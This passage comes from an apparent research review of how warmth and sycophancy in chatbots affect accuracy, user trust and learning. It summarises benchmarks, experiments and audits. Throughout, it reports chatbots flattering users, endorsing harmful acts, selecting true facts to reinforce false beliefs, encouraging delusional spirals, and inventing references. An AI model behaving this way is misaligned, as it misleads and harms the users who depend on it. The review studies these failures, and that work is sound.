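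The best evidence on current models comes from a benchmark of long conversations. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user pressure eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, over five messages each. One set of 390 scenarios tested whether the model gave in or flattered the user, and another 110 tested whether it was cold, for example by ignoring a fear the user had mentioned. With an ordinary system prompt, models failed the sycophancy scenarios 26–64% of the time but were seldom cold.

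The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first. They also tried one on four of the models that asked for accuracy, with warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6-Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
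| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

Prompting all four models to be both warm and accurate cut their sycophancy by about half or more without making any of them colder. A company could therefore make the ordinary versions more honest without making them less warm. The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy further, which suggests that a smaller conflict between warmth and accuracy remains.

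Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind and adjusted it until it scored well, so it may be less effective elsewhere. The benchmark also measures whether a model's judgements follow the evidence, not how often it gets facts wrong, so a model that resisted pressure perfectly could still give the wrong figure for foreign aid.

### Other instructions about style

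Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts, ranging from one that told the model to answer directly and avoid emotional language to one that put emotional connection first. As the prompts got warmer, GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. The warm prompt modelled on the Nature experiment lowered the model's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. But a prompt that called for warmth only in response to emotional content kept the mathematics score within about 1 point of the direct prompt's score and produced the highest TriviaQA score of the eight.

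The same warm prompt had different effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long, detailed instructions led it to work through problems more carefully, but its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. A style instruction can evidently change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the requested style, so a result from one prompt and one model is weak evidence about others.

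The effect of brevity on accuracy is harder to judge. Longer answers were slightly more accurate in the Nature experiment, but the cold models learned a concise style and did not become less accurate. Neither team varied length alone, so it is unclear whether asking for a short answer removes necessary explanation or only padding.

### What would show that the conflict is avoidable

A convincing test would train copies of a current model on different versions of the same answers: the originals, a plain rewrite, a warm rewrite, and a warm rewrite that always states corrections clearly. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something like the last version, using examples of "warm but honest" disagreement from people such as skilled therapists. Users would have to rate the two warm models as equally warm. Otherwise, the one trained to state corrections clearly might be more accurate only because it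 was colder.

The questions would need to include false beliefs, sad users and long conversations, and each model would need to answer with reasoning on and with it off. There would also need to be many questions, because if about 10% of answers are wrong, a researcher needs roughly 14,000 answers from each version to reliably detect a rise of 1 percentage point. Ibrahim and colleagues collected about three times as many answers from each model, although many were to the same questions.

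If the warm and honest version made no more errors than the original, and independent researchers got the same result with other models, the conflict between warmth and accuracy would come from how developers train for warmth. A discouraged user who believed that foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget would then get the correct figure as often from the warm and honest version as from the original.

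## How users judge, trust and check pleasant answers

Ordinary users can push chatbot companies toward accuracy only if they notice pleasing but wrong answers and then trust or use the product less. In several experiments, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, although they seem less forgiving when they can check the facts.

### One conversation with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared how 11 models and ordinary people respond to requests for advice. They counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do.

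| Messages | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | no comparison | 47% |

According to the abstract, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the first two rows, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from the human rate of zero for the Reddit posts. That rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. In reply to the general requests, models endorsed users far more often than they disapproved, but a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies.

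Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had sided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply or chatbot endorsed their behaviour.

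| Measure | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

People rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9–15% higher. In the two experiments that reported percentages for trust and future use, they trusted the agreeable chatbot 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the two kinds of chatbot equally objective. The agreeable one rarely told users that they were right. For example, when a user admitted pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years,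 a model answered that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the first experiment, some participants got a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one, and the chatbot's endorsement shifted both groups' views of the dispute about equally. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would probably not make its advice less harmful. Endorsement did raise trust in the chatbot's integrity slightly less when the reply was warm.

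The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Participants also only said whether they would return, which is weaker evidence than observing whether they did. Most importantly, a personal dispute has no answer to look up, so a user who prefers agreement there might still abandon a chatbot that gets facts wrong.

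### Whether users notice flattery and mind it

Many people choose an agreeable chatbot even when they have alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, so a company could find customers for a blunter product.

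In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The vast majority could not tell the two styles apart, and they rated both chatbots highly for helpfulness and reliability. One participant marked a chatbot down for reliability because it had blamed a problem on overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely. The researchers treat this as trusting the chatbot too little. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe the same situation, in which a source loses its reputation by contradicting a mistaken customer.

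Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it adopted the user's opinion. When the chatbot was full of compliments, agreeing with users made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust, but when its manner was neutral, agreeing raised their trust. Users may thus trust a chatbot less when its sycophancy is easiest to notice and more when it is hardest to notice.

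The best evidence that users favor accuracy comes from questions whose answers they can check. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked people to answer factual questions with either standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. Participants could verify the answers, and after a while they could choose whether to keep using the chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less and also relied on it less. The flattery in a purpose-built version may have been cruder than in a commercial product, but the result is consistent with users losing trust in a chatbot when they can see its errors.

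*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that only about 1.29% described a loss of trust. Some users welcomed the behaviour and compared it to that of a supportive therapist. The true share of users who lost trust is probably higher, because people who left ChatGPT in disgust may not have stayed to discuss it.

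### Who checks the answers

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne tested whether a warm tone makes people less careful. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. On the biodiversity question, the right answer was Colombia and the wrong one was Venezuela. Some participants got neutral answers, and the rest got the same answers with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the subject further. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

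Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were not significantly more or less likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

Warmth had no significant effect on checking or on how many questions participants got right. It did make participants more likely to pick the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong (p = 0.030). The odds of doing so were an estimated two times higher with the warm chatbot, so someone who would accept the neutral chatbot's error 40% of the time would accept the warm one's about 58% of the time. Accuracy need not fall as a result, because each question had three wrong options and a participant who switches from another wrong option to the chatbot's gets the same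 score.

This is weak evidence that warmth misleads people. It was the only significant result among eight tests of warmth, and warmth raised agreement with correct answers by nearly as much (p = 0.057), so people may have agreed with the warm chatbot more often whether or not it was right. The experiment doesn't show that warmth is harmless either. For questions the chatbot got wrong, the results are consistent with any effect from cutting participants' odds of a right answer by more than half to raising them by about a third. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78 on a 7-point scale, against 5.66 for the warm one), which left little room for warmth to make a difference.

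In a second experiment, with 407 people, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that neither warmth nor tailoring answers to the user's background increased reliance by raising trust. If warmth affects what people accept, it may do so through something other than trust.

Looking things up did not always help. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which websites disagree, so a search probably works better for simpler facts. Many people also abandoned the study when they learned they had to install an extension, so those who remained may not be typical.

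### Confidence, length and links

Other research gives tone a larger role. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse. They also cite Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), whose chatbot users were confident even when they were often wrong. Several said the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Xiao and colleagues (2024), however, found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. These studies need not conflict, because a personality, confident wording and a few emojis are different things.

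Users may approve of a flawed answer because it is long, as in the research that Wen and colleagues cited, or because it includes links. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises experiments in which users trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented. Trust usually fell once users checked the references. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users took citations as a quick sign of truth and did not investigate them further. Chatbots can invent sources as well as facts, so links give little protection to users who never open them.

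### Why people ask anyway

*AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI for news, all of whom preferred it to going directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar of Northwestern University, who worked on the interviews, said that they "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but find the convenience worth it for most purposes. They looked for names such as CNN among the citations, often without clicking the links. Some told Hagar that because they trusted CNN, they could trust what the AI told them.

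The interviewees used chatbots to get an overview of a subject and went to established outlets for important stories. That can be a sensible use of time. If one answer in ten is wrong and a check takes two minutes, a user spends about 20 minutes checking for each error found. This is worth doing for the dose of a medicine but probably not for an actor's age. By the same reasoning, the user who is wrong about foreign aid would not bother to check. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is.

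### How true facts can build a false belief

Careless reading is not the only danger. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model in which a perfectly rational user becomes almost certain of something false. In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

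1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to the strength of their belief. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 60% of the time and voice a fear of them 40% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two new facts, such as headlines about a study or a child's allergic reaction. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
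3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks, or makes up, whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced.
4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact that points towards safety multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are safe by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each fact that points towards danger divides them by 1.5. Being 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, the user must see 12 more facts pointing towards danger than towards safety, which almost never happens with an impartial chatbot.

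Now suppose that the chatbot may report only true facts but can choose between the two it has found. The chance that at least one of them points towards danger is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so a user who voices that fear hears a true fact supporting it 64% of the time instead of 40%. If the user kept voicing it, the lead of facts suggesting danger over facts suggesting safety would grow by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 per round and reach 12 after about 43 rounds on average. A user who says that vaccines are safe hears support 84% of the time, so the same chatbot helps that user reach the truth faster. If conversations never ended, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, compared with fewer than 1% with an impartial chatbot.

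Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that is always impartial to one that is always sycophantic. They also tested two remedies, restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning the user. A warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tries to work out from the conversation how often the chatbot is sycophantic. The table shows how often users became 99% sure of the falsehood.

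| Chatbot | User | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Unsuspecting | Rises with sycophancy, to 50% for a chatbot that is always sycophantic |
| True facts only | Unsuspecting | Lower, but above the impartial chatbot's rate even if only 10% of replies are sycophantic |
| May invent facts | Warned | Much lower, but above the impartial rate if 10–50% of replies are sycophantic |
| True facts only | Warned | Lower than for unsuspecting users, but above the impartial rate if 20% or more of replies are sycophantic |

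Both remedies help, but neither fully solves the problem. A warned user soon recognizes a chatbot that always agrees and stops learning from it, but has more trouble with one that is sometimes sycophantic and sometimes informative. For warned users, a chatbot that selects which true facts to report does more damage than one that invents facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. The simulated user has no other sources of information, such as a doctor, friends or a newspaper, and treats every reply as new evidence. The simulated user also never asks for the best case against their view, as a real person could.

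### Selected evidence in an experiment

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was any three even numbers, but someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" could take 8-10-12 as confirmation. Over three rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave participants more examples, and they rated how sure they were of their guess.

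| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed examples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Showed examples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did worst and left people more confident. Batista and Griffiths conclude that its ordinary behaviour resembles deliberate confirmation of people's guesses. The effect of selecting examples is less clear, because the difference between examples that fitted the guess and examples that broke it was not statistically significant, and random numbers beat both. Random sequences may have varied more, making it easier to see that evenness was all they had in common. A chatbot can evidently make people confident in a wrong answer without flattering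 them, if it keeps offering examples of what they already think.

### Conversations that went badly wrong

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. Many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The sample therefore cannot be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are or to compare harmed users' conversations with other people's.

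A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 78% of the time. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy by this count, or more than 70% when averaged over participants. The definition is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, which made up 36% of chatbot messages and can be ordinary politeness. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance, for example by calling a thought the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

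After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Attributing grand significance to the user also predicted a longer conversation. These correlations may arise because such messages keep people talking, or because people who are already absorbed both talk longer and prompt such messages. Moore and colleagues controlled for how far into the conversation a message came, but not for the user's state of mind.

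Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats. GPT-5 made up about 12% and was also sycophantic, but there were too few of these chats to tell whether it was less so than GPT-4o.

### Warnings and other changes to the interface

Lawmakers have proposed warning labels as a remedy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A control group saw no label, and everyone else saw one of three banners above the chat. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most severe banner repeated this warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships and wellbeing.

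The two explicit labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and their willingness to return to it. They did not reliably reduce people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the conflict. The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the labels lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. The labels may have a small effect on judgement that the experiment could not confirm. They did not change how understood and cared for people felt, which may be why the chatbot's agreement kept most of its influence.

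More specific warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with a chatbot set up to change their minds, and for some of them the interface pointed out its manipulative tactics during the conversation. The beliefs of those who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't. But a chatbot that pushes users towards a set goal is easier to expose than one that agrees with them. To flag unjustified agreement about foreign aid, the software would need the true figure, and it could then correct the answer instead.

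Displaying a chatbot's uncertainty to users has had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the chatbot more. Marking it on the connections between statements made them less confident in their own answers but also less likely to search the web or open the links, as if the markings were a substitute for checking. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen could be effective, and in which word-level uncertainty or withholding a direct answer reduced excessive reliance. These measures often slowed users down and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad ones.

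Another approach is to rephrase the user's message before the model answers it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, and that the effect grows as the user sounds more certain. Turning statements into questions reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An interface could do this automatically, so that "I'm sure foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget" reaches the model as "What share of the budget goes to foreign aid?"

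## How accurate chatbots are and what people learn from them

Published error rates for chatbots range from under 5% to 50%, largely because researchers ask different questions and count different things as errors.

### What the main audits counted

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the best-known audit. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster used the same 30 questions about the news, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", and some added their own. According to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), the journalists did not know which chatbot had written each answer.

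The EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the AI assistants' answers had a "significant issue", which the study's companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), defines as something that could materially mislead the user. An answer could have a significant issue even if every fact was correct, for instance if it left out an important viewpoint or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, which is the figure closest to what most people would call an error rate.

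Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If all four chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. ASIS International notes that the share of answers with a significant issue on the BBC's own questions fell from 51% in a February 2025 study to 37% in this one. The journalists reviewed only chatbots' answers, so the audit can't show whether a search engine or a news article would have misled people less.

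In February 2025, researchers gave five chatbots a harder test, asking each one 50 health questions for an audit published in BMJ Open. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. By this standard, half of the 250 answers were problematic and 20% were highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

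The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated the problem. About four-fifths of the highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They refused only two questions and answered the rest confidently, with few caveats.

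*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on much narrower questions. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a language model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about details in that day's BBC stories, in six languages. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% of the 2,100 questions correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%.

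When the researchers tried one day's questions without the five answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Real users rarely supply options, so the accuracy they get is probably lower than the headline figures. On the other hand, few users ask for details as obscure as the date a Turkish district separated from its neighbour.

### Tests of newer chatbots

More recent tests give mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an experiment in which NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard turned false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran into 30 questions for six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the error (Abu-Fadel, 2026,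 *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters because many more people see those than ask chatbots for news.

In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images, some even after Full Fact had published a correction. Well-known propaganda may be easier to recognise than the ordinary rumours that fact-checkers deal with.

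*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but the context wrong, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem legitimate. An audit that checks one fact at a time would miss these errors of context, as well as the selective reporting in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.

The accuracy of health information seems to depend on the chatbot. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examines 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 from each of four chatbots. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in 4 answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none. No answer was potentially harmful. Eleven answers per chatbot are too few to rank the chatbots reliably.

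Chatbots still have trouble providing reliable references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

### What causes the errors

None of these error rates shows that engagement pressure caused the errors. Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 wrong answers in their audit by cause. In 39% of cases, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it found a source on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. In 9%, the chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in a form that the scoring software couldn't read.

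Search problems also explain much of the gap between languages, which a tendency to please users would not produce. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that the five strongest chatbots got about 16% of Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5–8% in the other languages. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot found an English-language website and answered 10%, but the BBC's Hindi report said 7%.

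Old information also causes errors. In one example from the EBU and BBC toolkit, Copilot said that NATO had 30 members. It had accurately cited a 2023 article, but Sweden had since joined, bringing the total to 32. The toolkit lists 38 ways a chatbot can fail and mentions sycophancy in only one, as an example of being too sensitive to how a question is worded.

Engagement pressure could still contribute indirectly to errors. A failed search explains why a chatbot lacks the answer, but not why it gives one anyway. Users' preference for confident replies may be part of the reason. Suzgun and colleagues' main test can't show whether this is true, because it required the chatbots to pick an option. It also couldn't detect much sycophancy, because a neutral question contains no belief to agree with.

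### Questions that contain a mistake

Suzgun and colleagues also tested the chatbots with questions about North American news in which they had changed one detail to introduce a mistake. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure, 53%, came from a different organisation. The chatbots could choose one of five percentages or "insufficient information to answer".

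On ordinary questions, the four chatbots in this test got 88–96% right. The table shows how they did on 100 altered questions each.

| Chatbot | Noticed the mistake | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

This is the audit result closest to sycophancy. Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots took the user's version of events as true and then looked for information that fitted it. Similarly, a chatbot asked why the United States spends a quarter of its budget on foreign aid could list several true reasons for giving aid without mentioning that the figure is wrong.

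The scoring probably makes the chatbots look worse than they would in conversation. The researchers count a response as accurate only if the chatbot declines to answer, so a chatbot that explained who had published the 53% figure but then picked 53% would be marked wrong. Claude detected the mistake in 78% of the questions and chose the right option in 46%, so in at least 32% it detected the mistake but was still marked wrong. A user would learn more from the explanation than from the choice of option. Even so, GPT-5 missed 64% of the mistakes.

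Sycophancy is one possible explanation. A model with no tendency to please might still treat a multiple-choice question as sound, or fail to detect one wrong name in a long sentence. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a model's responses when a user asserts the false detail and when a user asks whether it is true.

The NPR test also used false premises, and chatbots handled them much better. The chatbots had had six more months of development, but a false story about who bombed a monastery is also easier to spot than a wrong attribution. How much such failures matter depends on how often users make mistakes in their questions, which Suzgun and colleagues did not measure. If one question in ten contained a mistake, GPT-5's accuracy in this test would fall from 88% to about 81%.

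### Learning from chatbots and from web searches

Experiments on learning are more encouraging than the audits. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 British adults use either a chatbot or a search engine to research two political topics, such as immigration or climate change. Participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements from 1 to 7 before and after their research.

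| Research method | Agreement with true statements | Agreement with false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | +0.13 | −0.18 |
| Search engine | +0.08 | −0.10 |

Both groups ended up slightly better informed, and the chatbot group took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search group. The difference between the groups' gains could easily be due to chance. The data are not precise enough to establish Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots and search engines work equally well. In their statistical model, research had an average effect of 0.26, and the difference between the two methods could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be worse by about a third of the average effect, or better by half of it.

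In a separate trial with 1,711 people, participants who used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support their existing beliefs learned about as much as those who used ordinary GPT-4o. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a pleasing chatbot leaves people misinformed.

This result deserves some caution. The researchers chose the topics, so many participants may have asked neutral questions that gave the chatbot little to agree with. A chatbot can support someone's opinion on immigration while giving accurate figures. And ordinary GPT-4o was already fairly sycophantic, so the two versions may not have differed much.

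American experiments had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people in two nationally representative samples to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and tested them on crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but Google users learned about as much and were about as confident. ChatGPT users understood the material they had researched better than Google users did.

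In the weeks around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) gave California voters either an ordinary digital voter guide or a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident. Like Boukes and Hameleers's study of satirical fact-checks, this experiment mainly tests the format, because both groups had access to similar official information. It shows how a chatbot can perform when it has a reliable source and no commercial reason to please anyone.

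The least favourable results concern depth of knowledge. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* summarises seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who used a standard web search, even when both groups saw the same facts. Melumad, one of the researchers, reports in *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search* that adding links to the AI's answers did not lead people to look further into the topic. This is probably because a summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources.

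These findings are compatible with the others. Someone can recognise that a statement about crime is true without being able to explain it, so agreement ratings may not reflect a loss of depth. BallotBot's users did well on in-depth questions, but the other group had a voter guide, which is already a summary, so neither group had to piece the information together from scattered web pages.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

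A chatbot can also change firmly held beliefs when instructed to disagree. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

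| Experiment | What participants got | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| First | Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Warning that the chatbot would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| First | Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
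| Second | Ordinary conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One message written for the participant | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although differences smaller than about 6 points could have gone undetected. People also tended to change their minds more when the conversation relied on factual argument rather than on rapport or storytelling. In the second experiment, 23% of people who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about something else.

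So a chatbot doesn't have to flatter people to persuade them of the truth. But Costello and colleagues told theirs to disagree, and a commercial chatbot trained on users' approval might not do so unprompted. The participants had also signed up for a study. In the second experiment, 5.1% of those whose theory the chatbot disputed left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed an unrelated topic. That difference may be due to chance, but if it held in ordinary use, a company that tracked only usage would conclude that disagreeing with users drives a few of them away.

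### Whether chatbots reach people who avoid the news

The argument for soft news was that it informed people who would otherwise have ignored politics. Chatbots mostly don't do this, because the people who consume the most news are also the most likely to use chatbots for news, and chatbots seldom bring up politics unasked.

Chatbots may offer a different kind of by-product learning from soft news. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users asked for in conversations that touched on politics. Many of these conversations were about practical matters such as state services, taxes and courts. Someone who wants help with a benefits form may learn how the programme works without caring about politics. Soft news seldom covered this kind of domestic policy.

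BallotBot gives some support to Baum's idea that people learn more when information takes less effort to get. It made becoming informed seem easier to voters who knew less to begin with. But the researchers gave those voters the chatbot, and others like them might never have looked for one. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied another voting-advice chatbot and found that daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge than people who rarely or never used chatbots. The people most comfortable with chatbots may therefore benefit most.

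### Whether people learn or only feel informed

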